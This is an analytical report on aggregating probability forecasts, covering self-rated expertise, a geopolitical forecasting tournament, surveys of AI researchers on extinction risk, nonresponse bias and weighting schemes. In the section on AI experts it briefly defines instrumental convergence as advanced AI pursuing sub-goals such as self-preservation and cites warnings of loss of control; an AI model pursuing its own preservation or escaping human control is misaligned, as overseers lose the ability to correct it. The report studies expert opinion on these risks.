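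That comparison is too harsh because both methods faced the same questions and would have done badly on the same surprises. The right test uses the spread of the question-by-question differences between their scores, which the paper doesn't report. If the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.95 across questions, the difference of 0.007 would have a standard error of about 0.004, so it would fall just short of the usual threshold of two standard errors. With the same correlation, the lead of 0.020 over the simple moving average would be about five standard errors. So the model very probably beats the simple moving average, but its advantage over the plain filter could be due to chance.

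### The bias factors

The estimated bias factors were below 1 for all five self-rating groups, so every group was underconfident. People who rated themselves a 5 were the least underconfident, with a posterior probability (the probability after taking the data into account) of approximately 1.0. The posterior probability that underconfidence fell at every step from 1 to 5 was lower, at 0.87, because the model could not separate people who chose 1 from people who chose 2. Merging those two groups raised the probability of a strict ordering to approximately 1.0. Satopää and colleagues conclude that people are poor at judging how little they know about an unfamiliar subject.

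These results concern groups, and the paper warns against reading them as statements about individuals, who may be well calibrated or even overconfident.

The ordering is informative about the ratings, but it applies to fairly few forecasts. More than half of all ratings were at the two levels that the model couldn't separate, 34% were a 3, and only 8.2% were a 4. The clearest finding, which concerns the top group, is based on about one rating in fifty.

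### What did the ratings contribute?

The hierarchical model differs from the plain filter in two ways at once. It has a separate bias factor for each rating, and it uses past outcomes to set the overall scale. Satopää and colleagues report only two of the four possible combinations (scores by question):

| | No calibration | Calibration on past outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| One bias factor for everybody | 0.089 | Not reported |
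| One bias factor per self-rating | Not reported | 0.082 |

The missing entry at the top right would show how much of the gain came from the ratings. To fill it in, a researcher would run the plain filter, divide its log-odds by a single β fitted to the training questions, and score it on the same ten test sets. The improvement from 0.089 to that score would be the gain from calibration, and any further improvement to 0.082 would be the gain from ratings. Another good check would be to shuffle the ratings at random among the forecasters and refit the full model. If the score hardly changed, the ratings were contributing very little.

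In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a formula close to the missing version on data from over 1,300 experts. Its single parameter multiplies the average log-odds of the whole crowd. But the formula pools forecasts only once and doesn't track a belief from day to day, so its results can't substitute for the missing version's.

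The two moving averages both weight people by self-rating and differ only in that one adds a beta curve for calibration. Adding the curve improved the score by question from 0.102 to 0.091, a gain of 0.011, while the full model gained 0.007 over the plain filter. Calibration could therefore account for all of the model's gain, although the simple moving average started from a worse score and had more room to improve.

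Better evidence comes from Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. They took 80 two-outcome questions from the first year of the tournament and split each question's forecasters at the median self-rating. They pooled each half's forecasts and looked for the multiplier on the pooled log-odds that gave the best Brier score.

| Group and pool | Best multiplier | Brier score before sharpening | Brier score after sharpening |
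|---|---|---|---|
| Higher self-ratings, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Lower self-ratings, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Higher self-ratings, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Lower self-ratings, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Before sharpening, the half with higher self-ratings had the more accurate pool. After each half was sharpened with its own multiplier, the order reversed, and the self-described non-experts were more accurate with both the mean and the median. Much of what looked like expertise was greater willingness to move away from 50%, and a multiplier can make that adjustment to anyone's forecasts. The reversal itself deserves less trust, because Baron and colleagues fitted the multipliers to the same questions they scored and didn't test whether the two halves differed. They offered the numbers to illustrate a different argument. Still, this is the closest thing to an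 isolated test of the ratings, and it gives no sign that self-described experts had more to contribute after correcting for timidity.

The same numbers allow a rough calculation of how much the ratings could help inside the hierarchical model. The multipliers for the medians correspond to bias factors of 1/1.78 = 0.56 for the higher half and 1/2.34 = 0.43 for the lower half. Suppose that n people forecast on the same day, with noise variance σ². The error variance of the pooled crowd belief is then

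with a factor for each group: σ² / (n × average of b²)

with one well-calibrated factor for everybody: σ² / (n × (average of b)²)

For equal numbers of people at 0.56 and 0.43, the average of b² is 0.249 and the square of the average is 0.245. Knowing the ratings is therefore worth about as much as having 2% more forecasters. A finer scale could do better, but even factors of 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for the five levels, in the proportions seen in the tournament, would be worth only about 8% more forecasters. That is because so few people chose the top two levels. (The ratings would help more on a day when unusually many self-rated experts turned up, since a model with one factor would mistake their boldness for news.)

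Baron and colleagues also estimated the noise in each half, which lets us check the model's assumption that all groups are equally noisy. Before shrinking towards 50%, the standard deviation in log-odds was 2.47 for the higher half and 2.98 for the lower half. Multiplying each by its half's bias factor gives 1.39 and 1.27 for the forecasts people actually gave. These are close, so the assumption seems reasonable for this tournament.

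Two reports assess the ratings directly, but they are harder to use because they give no figures. Baron and colleagues found that weighting people by self-rated expertise improved Brier scores, and that the best weights gave the lowest levels zero weight. Ungar and colleagues, who worked on the same tournament, called the benefit "marginal". In their view, people have some idea of when they are ignorant but are relatively poor at judging how their knowledge compares with others'. Both reports can be true if the improvement was small. A small improvement would also fit the wider literature, in which McAndrew and colleagues found that methods using information about the forecasters improve only marginally on equal weights.

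### What helped more

Ungar and colleagues compared three additions to a simple average. The largest gain came from sharpening, which meant multiplying the pooled log-odds by 3 to 4, enough to turn 60% into 77% to 84%. Reducing the weight of older forecasts also helped. The smallest gain came from giving more weight to people with high scores on tests of intelligence, numeracy and political knowledge, even though strong forecasters scored higher on those tests. Given how little measured ability added, it isn't surprising that self-rated expertise also adds little.

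A track record seems more useful than either. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 events, either by trading in a prediction market or by stating probabilities in a poll. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. But polls of people working in teams beat the market once the researchers discounted old forecasts, gave more weight to people with better past accuracy, and recalibrated the result. None of these adjustments used self-rated expertise. These polls' advantage was greatest at the start of long-running questions.

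According to the forum post *research summary prediction polling*, the best pooling algorithm improved accuracy by 35% over an unweighted average, while training people and putting them in teams each improved it by about 10%. The 35% is for the whole algorithm, so it doesn't show how much past accuracy contributed. Selecting people can work as well as weighting them. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Crowd prediction systems* that small, elite crowds outperformed larger ones.

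How people update is also informative. Ungar and colleagues found that strong forecasters make more predictions. Atanasov (2021) describes a study that relates accuracy to how often people update, how far they move, and how readily they confirm their earlier forecast. A pooling method can observe all of these while a question is still open, but it needs outcomes to measure past accuracy or find the right amount of sharpening. The plain filter doesn't need outcomes, so its 0.089 is a fairer guide than 0.082 to what the method could achieve on questions like the tournament's if none had resolved yet.

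In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues separated three ways that pooling methods improve accuracy: reducing systematic bias, reducing random noise, and extracting more valid information from the forecasts. Simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and Bayesian methods do all three. Self-ratings could in principle help extract more information by identifying people who know something the others don't, but a model that turns each rating into a fixed multiplier can't identify those people on a particular question.

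*Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* (2018) uses a more flexible method on the same tournament's data: a neural network that predicts which of two forecasters will be closer to the truth on a given question, based on their past performance, the topics they have done well on and their stated confidence in the forecast. Ranking people this way gave substantially better Brier scores than a standard weighted pool. Because the network used confidence ratings and track records together, this result doesn't isolate the value of self-assessment either.

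## What do surveys and panels of AI experts record?

No source of AI forecasts combines the geopolitical tournament's large crowds, daily forecasts, self-ratings and known outcomes. The biggest surveys reach thousands of researchers, but at most once a year. The main panel questions the same people repeatedly but rarely repeats a question. Most of the outcomes being forecast are years away.

### How the main sources collect forecasts

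The Expert Survey on Progress in AI counts anyone who has recently published at a leading AI venue as an expert. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 wave in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences or in one journal, found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and emailed them all. About 1,600 messages bounced, and 2,778 of the remaining people, or 15%, responded. The 2022 wave went to a random half of the authors at two of the conferences, and 738 people, or 17%, took part.

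These totals overstate how many people answered any one question, because each person saw a random selection of the questions. In 2023 about 250 people estimated when AI would be able to do each task, 774 gave estimates for the full automation of labour, and 1,714 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The smaller groups should still resemble the whole because the selection was random. The dates are a bigger problem for a model that tracks beliefs over time, such as a Kalman filter. The previous wave closed in early August 2022 and all the 2023 answers arrived between 11 and 24 October, so the model would have two bursts of forecasts and none from the 14 months between them.

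Each wave also draws a new sample. Some people have probably answered more than once, but the published comparisons compare samples rather than follow individuals. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which the survey's leader wrote in October 2025, lists a fourth wave in 2024 with results still to come.

The survey has no formal procedure for resolving its questions. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year, should it choose to, and people can easily disagree about whether a task meets that standard. Grace and colleagues kept asking about every task from the 2016 wave, whether or not they thought AI had already done it. Some forecasts have still reached their target date, since people who gave the chance of a milestone within ten years in 2016 were forecasting what would happen by 2026.

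The organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) chose prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same surveys. Murphy and colleagues report that, in the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and together wrote over 460,000 words explaining their forecasts.

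LEAP surveys its panel every month, but each wave has its own theme, such as robotics or scientific discovery, and most questions appear only once. The first question that the Forecasting Research Institute repeated was about AI's impact by 2040. Of the 399 people on the panel, 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both times, so the comparison leaves out about a third of the panel. Most of the published questions ask about 2030 or later, though one in the eighth wave asks about the end of 2026.

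In 2022 Karger and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity, argued about them in teams and revised their answers. The organisers chose the experts from applicants after reviewing their backgrounds. Many of the experts worked on threats other than AI. For the question about extinction from AI, Grace and colleagues list a combined 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks, and 15 people who study existential risk in general.

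Surveys of AI safety leaders are smaller still. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* describes one sent directly to the research team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Respondents ticked one box if they had done a lot of technical safety research and another if they had done a lot of work on governance or strategy. Each box is a rough self-rating with only two levels, and it applies equally to every question in the survey. In February 2026, a survey of people attending a summit on existential security produced 59 responses that the respondents agreed to make public.

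Finally, individual specialists make public statements. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported a departing Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years. The same month, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A pool could include the first statement as "above 10%, by 2036", but Christiano's has no number or date, so anyone pooling it would have to invent both. Specialists also choose when to speak, and those whose opinions haven't changed have little reason to say so.

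| Source | Who answered | Recruitment | Response rate | Same people return? | Do questions repeat? | Basis of expertise | Questions resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical tournament, 2011–13 | 2,365 forecasters | Societies, alumni groups, blogs, word of mouth | Not applicable (open call) | Yes | Revisions possible at any time | Self-rating on each question | All 166 |
| Expert Survey, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Email to authors at six venues | 15% | New sample each wave | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | Publications | No formal resolution |
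| LEAP, since 2025 | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 of the public | Organisers chose the experts | About two thirds of experts and superforecasters answered both waves 1 and 8 | Yes | First repeat after nine months | Job and standing in the field | Few |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 80 experts, 89 superforecasters | Experts applied, organisers screened | Not applicable (open call) | Yes, during the tournament | Revisions during the tournament | Field of work | Some short-range ones |
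| Summit survey, 2026 | 59 safety leaders | Summit attendees | Not published | One survey | No | Invitation to the summit | None |
| Public statements | Whoever speaks up | None | Not applicable | If they choose | If they choose | Reputation | Few could be |

AI Digest runs a yearly survey that asks about AI progress over the year ahead. Of the AI sources, it comes closest to the tournament in having known outcomes to compare forecasts with. Its 2025 questions have resolved, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Anyone can take the survey, so its respondents are people who follow AI forecasting closely enough to find it.

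### Researchers, safety specialists and skilled forecasters

People often call all of these respondents "AI experts", but they belong to three populations with different qualifications.

AI researchers know how the technology works, but most haven't studied its long-term consequences. In the 2023 survey, only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when machines would match humans at everything, and 10.3% to the social impacts of machines that are smarter than people. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

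That finding may mean that people become worried once they understand the arguments, or that only people who are already worried learn the vocabulary. The same ambiguity affects every survey of safety specialists. They know the arguments best, but many of them entered the field because they found those arguments convincing. One critic of the 2026 summit survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a particular set of views, given them memos defending some of those views, and then polled them. An organiser accepted that the event drew on one community but thought the memos had influenced the answers much less than the critic supposed.

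LEAP defines superforecasters by their past accuracy. Most finished in the top 2% in a year of the IARPA tournament, and the rest were top performers on a public forecasting website that followed it. Their skill is therefore much better documented than anyone else's, but the evidence comes from geopolitical questions that mostly resolved within months.

The three groups gave very different answers. In 2023, researchers gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI. The summit's attendees gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause. The tournament's superforecasters gave 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. The wording accounts for part of the gap, since disempowerment is a broader outcome than extinction, but nobody knows how much.

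If everyone gave their group's median answer, a linear pool of 95 researchers and 5 summit attendees would be 6%, while a pool of 70 researchers and 30 attendees would be 11%. The difference comes entirely from the mix of respondents.

Murphy and colleagues found that forecasts from LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed little, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. Adding more economists would probably change LEAP's forecasts little, but adding people who had chosen to work on catastrophic risk could change them a good deal, at least on questions about catastrophe.

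### Who doesn't answer

The same problem can arise within a single population if people's opinions affect whether they respond. Suppose that 20% of AI researchers put the chance of some catastrophe at 30%, while the other 80% put it at 2%. The mean is 7.6%. Now suppose that a quarter of the worried group answer a survey but only an eighth of the others do. The overall response rate is 15%, as in the 2023 survey, but a third of the respondents are worried:

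| | All researchers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 7.6% | 11.3% |
| Log-odds pool | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| Median | 2% | 2% |

Sending ten times as many invitations would give the same wrong means with a smaller margin of error. The hierarchical model wouldn't help either, since it needs representative forecasters. The median avoids this error here only because the worried group, though overrepresented, is still a minority of respondents.

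Grace and colleagues took several steps to prevent this. Their invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after people offered the money in a pilot responded at a substantially higher rate. They also sent at least four reminders. About 15% of those who opened the survey answered nothing, but 95% of those who answered any question finished, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

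They also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia 84% as likely.

These imbalances matter only if the under-represented groups hold different opinions. Industry and academic researchers had the same median for extinction risk, 5%. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but were only about a tenth of either sample. The clearest difference was that respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everybody else and gave a higher median for extinction risk, 10%. They made up about 39% of those who answered the timing question.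 If we treat "studied in Asia" and "lives in Asia" as the same thing, correcting for their lower response rate raises that share to about 46% and brings the average date forward by less than a year. This imbalance therefore makes AI look slightly further off and safer than a balanced sample would.

The comparison covers only characteristics that someone can look up. Two researchers of the same age, country and citation count may still differ in whether they find the subject ridiculous, and that could well decide whether they respond.

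AI Impacts addresses part of this worry with a worst-case calculation. Even if the 5% of people who dropped out and another 5% who skipped the second question about extinction were the least concerned, the medians would stay at 5%. But this covers only people who started the survey. A similar calculation for the 85% who never responded is less reassuring. Among respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. That share would fall below half among everyone invited if it were below about 48.6% among non-respondents, only nine percentage points lower than among respondents.

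AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that roughly 10% of non-respondents might have declined the survey because of their opinions. If all of them would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, then 53% of everyone invited would still answer 5% or more. That share would fall to half if the first group made up about 16% of non-respondents. So the typical AI researcher probably does see at least a 5% chance of something like extinction, but the margin is thinner than a sample of 2,778 suggests.

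(A lower response rate makes surprisingly little difference to this calculation. AI Impacts contrasts its 15% with the 4% of a more recent and larger survey of AI researchers. With the same answers and a 4% response rate, the gap needed would be eight points instead of nine. The reasons people have for not responding matter more than how many of them there are.)

The opposite concern is that AI safety enthusiasts were overrepresented in the survey. AI Impacts tested this by keeping only the respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, so the enthusiasts can't account for the headline figure. The results for people who had thought more are harder to use, because two of Grace and colleagues' tables seem to conflict. In one, 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a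 great deal" gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, which would put the group's median above 10%. In the other, the median for those who had "thought more" is 5%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey in which nobody controlled who answered. The audience at a Harvard event answered a version of the 2023 extinction question before the event began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the original. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, but the event survey also used slightly different wording and answer categories, and took place more than two years later.

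### When the panel is the judge

Some of LEAP's most quoted questions have no outcome to look up. No official measure exists for whether AI progress has been "rapid", so the organisers ask panelists to predict what the panel will say when the time comes. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defends this method because it lets the organisers reward accurate forecasts on subjects otherwise too vague to score.

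A question in the first wave described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

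On 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. Four days later, Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario involved a great deal of progress and that panelists had no way to choose near-stagnation. Murphy replied that "best matching" also covered slower worlds, and agreed that the report should include that phrase. Murphy added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

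On 20 November Bouchard added a more serious objection. The panelists had predicted a vote share, and nobody had asked them for a probability. The two numbers can differ widely. For example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win the election.

Two panelists could both have answered 23% while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. The first might think the evidence in 2030 will be so clear that everybody votes the same way, and see a 23% chance that they all vote "rapid". Her expected vote share and her probability of rapid progress would then both be 23%. The second might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway, so his probability of rapid progress would be zero. They would agree only on the chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will say "rapid". This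 assumes that both reported the average share they expected. If the first panelist had reported the most likely share instead, she would have answered 0%.

By 2 December the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected the report. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. In its announcement, the institute made the same change to the 28% figure for the slow scenario.

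The correction matters because pooling methods assume that their inputs are probabilities. Sharpening 23% to, say, 10% makes sense if 23% is an underconfident probability, but there is no reason to move a predicted vote share away from 50%. The original report also contains a second 23%, the share of experts whose median forecast was that AI would score at least 90% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. That figure isn't a probability of the event either.

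The eighth wave asked a better question on a similar subject. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. They then gave the year in which they expect this, if it happens. The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all economically useful non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labour. Researchers can pool the probabilities because they all refer to an event that either happens or doesn't.

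These are still forecasts about a panel as well as about AI. Someone who expects such a system in 2035, but thinks colleagues will take three years to admit it, should answer 2038. The answer also depends on who will be on the panel by then. LEAP's monthly surveys are due to run through 2028, so the organisers will have to bring the panelists back to vote even on the scenario question for 2030.

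## Does self-rated expertise identify better forecasters?

Weighting AI experts by their self-ratings makes sense only if people who rate themselves highly forecast more accurately. Researchers have mostly found a weak relationship or none, though some results are more favourable.

### Status and accuracy among life scientists

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested 123 life scientists, from novices to people with decades of experience, in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. After brief introductions, participants privately rated everyone in their workshop, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on test questions about the workshop's subject. They then answered five to ten factual questions, discussed the group's answers and answered again.

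People's ratings of their own expertise agreed closely with the average rating from their peers, with an overall correlation of 0.85. The correlation was high even in workshops of near-strangers who had heard each other speak for about a minute. But peer ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The table below uses distance from the true answer as the measure of accuracy, so a negative correlation means that highly rated people did better.

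| Workshop | People | Questions | Correlation before discussion | Correlation after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

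None of these correlations is statistically significant, but each workshop could detect only a strong relationship, because a correlation in a group of 20 has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. The data are therefore less decisive than Burgman and colleagues' conclusion that status can't identify the most accurate people. Nine of the twelve correlations are in the direction of better accuracy. Their average across the workshops, with more weight on the larger ones, is about −0.19 before discussion and −0.18 after it. The standard error is 0.10, so both averages fall just short of significance.

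With so few questions, luck would also make any real relationship look weaker. If half the variation in people's scores came from luck, a true correlation of −0.30 would be measured as −0.21. The results are therefore compatible with either a modest link between status and accuracy or no link.

The published comparison uses peer ratings, so it doesn't directly measure how well self-ratings predict accuracy. But the two kinds of rating were so similar that a very different result for self-ratings would be surprising.

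Even a modest link may be of little use if the alternative is to average everybody's answers. The group average did about as well as the most highly rated person, or better, although in the risk analysis workshop that person came out slightly ahead. (The comparison flatters the groups a little, because it sets their average after discussion against the top-rated person's answers before it. Discussion improved accuracy in all six workshops.)

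### Self-ratings in the geopolitical tournament

More direct evidence comes from the tournament that supplied the hierarchical model's data. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) studied 515 people who forecast alone and made at least two forecasts on each of ten or more questions. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured possible signs of skill on one half, and checked how well these predicted accuracy on the other. For the 404 people with self-ratings, the correlation between self-rated expertise and accuracy was 0.00.

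The last column of the next table converts each correlation into the probability that, of two randomly chosen people, the one with the better value of the indicator is also the more accurate forecaster. The conversion assumes that the indicator and accuracy both follow a normal distribution.

| Indicator | Needs outcomes? | Correlation with accuracy (ignoring sign) | Chance of picking the better forecaster |
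|---|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | Yes | 0.74 | 77% |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecast | No | 0.60 | 70% |
| Small updates | No | 0.45 | 65% |
| Frequent updates | No | 0.32 | 60% |
| Reasoning tests | No | 0.27 | 59% |
| Political knowledge tests | No | 0.10 | 53% |
| Advanced degree | No | 0.01 | 50% |
| Self-rated expertise | No | 0.00 | 50% |

Atanasov and Himmelstein sort indicators of forecasting skill into five kinds, roughly from strongest to weakest: accuracy, agreement with peers, forecasting behaviour, psychological traits and expertise. They also cite Philip Tetlock's earlier study of professional political experts, in which self-rated relevance of expertise correlated at only 0.09 with calibration, too small to be significant.

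People differed consistently in how much expertise they claimed. A person's average rating on one half of the questions had a correlation of 0.97 with their average on the other half. In this tournament, however, those differences were unrelated to accuracy.

That is compatible with the hierarchical model's finding that the top-rated group was the least underconfident, because forecasters can be bolder without being more accurate. Suppose two people each pick the right side of 70% of questions, but one always gives the favoured side 60% and the other always gives it 80%. The bolder forecaster scores better when right and worse when wrong, and these differences cancel out, so both have an expected Brier score of 0.22.

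The zero correlation compares people using each person's average self-rating, so it doesn't show whether someone who rates herself a 4 on Greek debt and a 2 on Sudan forecasts better on Greek debt. Self-ratings could be useless for ranking people and still show which questions each person knows most about.

### More favourable results

Self-assessment has predicted accuracy better in crowds where some people know very little. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academics, along with several hundred students and online workers, to predict how hard people would work in 15 versions of an online task. Forecasters also estimated how many of their 15 predictions would be within 100 points of the truth. Among online workers, those who expected five more correct predictions had an average error 44 points smaller. The difference was 25 points among students,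 and smaller and not statistically significant among academics.

DellaVigna and Pope also tested several outward signs of expertise. Among the academics, seniority, field, having published on the topic and having used the same online workforce did not improve accuracy. Academics with more citations were, if anything, slightly less accurate, although the forecasters had expected the opposite.

*How expertise mediates the effects of numerical and textual communication* (Beauchamp, Shugars and colleagues) found a similar divide between low and high self-ratings. Volunteers and paid online workers forecast 16 quantities, such as the price of Bitcoin and a candidate's share of the vote in Finland. Higher self-ratings went with better accuracy among people whose average rating was below 2 out of 5, but with worse accuracy among those above 3. This pattern comes from a curve fitted through scattered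 points, so the cutoffs are approximate.

Both results suggest that ratings can separate people who know almost nothing about a subject from people who know something. A survey of AI specialists has few respondents who know almost nothing, so ratings can improve it less than they can improve a survey of the public.

Some of the oldest evidence is the most encouraging. In the 1960s researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method, in which people answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts* (Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg, 1964) used people's ratings of their own competence to compute the consensus. Another RAND study, *The Delphi Method, III*, examined whether self-ratings could identify more accurate subgroups.

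In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) divided 151 students into eight groups and asked each group 20 questions about events up to about six months away. The students rated their own knowledge on every question. A group's combined self-rating correlated at −0.60 with the error of its median answer, so groups that felt more knowledgeable were usually closer to the truth. In earlier experiments with almanac questions, whose answers were in reference books, the correlation was −0.46.

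That is a much stronger relationship than the tournament showed for self-ratings, but Dalkey and Brown were predicting how accurate a group's answer would be rather than choosing between its members. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, had already concluded that combined self-ratings give a meaningful estimate of a group answer's accuracy.

Disagreement within the group was about as informative as the ratings. The spread of answers had a correlation of 0.63 with error, and combining spread with self-ratings raised this to 0.67, increasing the variation explained from 40% to 45%. A survey that already publishes the spread of its forecasts would therefore gain only a little by also publishing average self-ratings. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, called the conventional Delphi method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

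### Thousands of people and one person

A weak correlation between self-rated expertise and accuracy can be easy to detect in a large group but nearly useless for choosing between two people. Suppose the true correlation is 0.1. With 2,365 people, the size of the tournament data, the standard error is about 0.02, so a researcher would almost certainly detect the correlation. People who rated themselves 4 or 5 would be more accurate on average than those who chose 1 or 2, and you could estimate the difference with a model. But if you picked two people at random from this group and trusted the one with the higher rating, you would choose the better forecaster only 53% of the time.

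Averaging makes the crowd-level result possible. Among 500 people who rate themselves a 4, overrating and underrating partly cancel out, but nothing offsets a single specialist's tendency to rate themselves too high or too low.

This also limits what a small panel can learn about whether its members' self-ratings predict accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, a researcher needs about 780 people with scored forecasts, and for a correlation of 0.2, about 190. A survey of 59 safety leaders would have been too small to reliably detect either, even if all of its questions had resolved.

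### What ratings do to a five-person pool

Suppose five specialists estimate the chance of some event at 10%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, and rate their own expertise 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in that order. The ordinary mean is 28%. The simplest way to use the ratings is as weights:

(1×10 + 2×10 + 3×20 + 4×40 + 5×60) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 550/15 = 36.7%

The log-odds pool rises from 24% to 33%. The median doubles, from 20% to 40%, because the two highest-rated people now hold 60% of the weight.

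Unequal weights also make the pool depend on fewer people. A standard measure of this is the effective number of experts, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)² / (1² + 2² + 3² + 4² + 5²) = 225/55 = 4.1

If all five people's forecasts were equally noisy, these weights would raise the variance of the pooled forecast by 22%, almost as much as losing one person would. Weighting by self-rating has to improve accuracy enough to offset that increase.

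If errors are independent and nobody is biased, the best weights are inversely proportional to each person's error variance. Weights of 1 to 5 are therefore right only if someone with a rating of 1 has five times the error variance of someone with a rating of 5. The tournament data do not support a difference that large. The noise that Baron and colleagues estimated after correcting for timidity implies that forecasters in the lower half of self-ratings had about 1.5 times the error variance of those in the upper half. That would roughly justify weights of 1 for the two lowest ratings, 1.25 for the middle one and 1.5 for the two highest.

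| Weights for the five people | Linear pool | Effective number of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 28.0% | 5.0 |
| 1, 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.5 | 31.2% | 4.8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 36.7% | 4.1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 41.0% | 3.3 |

The last row uses the same ratings on a scale that starts at 0 instead of 1. Nobody's expertise or opinion has changed, but the pooled forecast rises by another four points and one person's forecast gets no weight. The numbers on a rating scale only put people in order. Using them as weights treats someone who chose 4 as twice as expert as someone who chose 2, which no respondent has claimed.

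Weighting has a large effect here because the people with high ratings also gave high forecasts. The change in the linear pool equals the covariance between ratings and forecasts divided by the average rating. In this example, the change is 26/3, or 8.7 percentage points. If ratings and forecasts were unrelated, weighting would not change the expected pool. So whenever self-ratings make a big difference, the survey's organisers have to ask why the self-described experts hold different beliefs.

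Learning about the subject may lead people to higher estimates. In that case, the people who rate themselves 4 or 5 know something the others don't, and moving the pool towards them is justified. Alternatively, people who already find the event likely may read more about it, take jobs in the field and come to see themselves as experts. Suppose half a group puts the probability at 10% and the other half at 50%, for reasons unconnected with knowledge. If the 50% half rate themselves 5 and the others rate themselves 2, weighting by self-rating moves the pool from 30% to 38.6% without making it more accurate.

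Field's finding that the least worried AI experts knew least about safety concepts has the same ambiguity. A panel could help separate the two explanations by following newcomers. If people with no strong opinion raise their estimates as they study the subject, learning probably explains part of the link between knowledge and worry. If worried people are more likely to start studying it, the ratings mostly reflect interest in the subject.

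### Ratings in a small field

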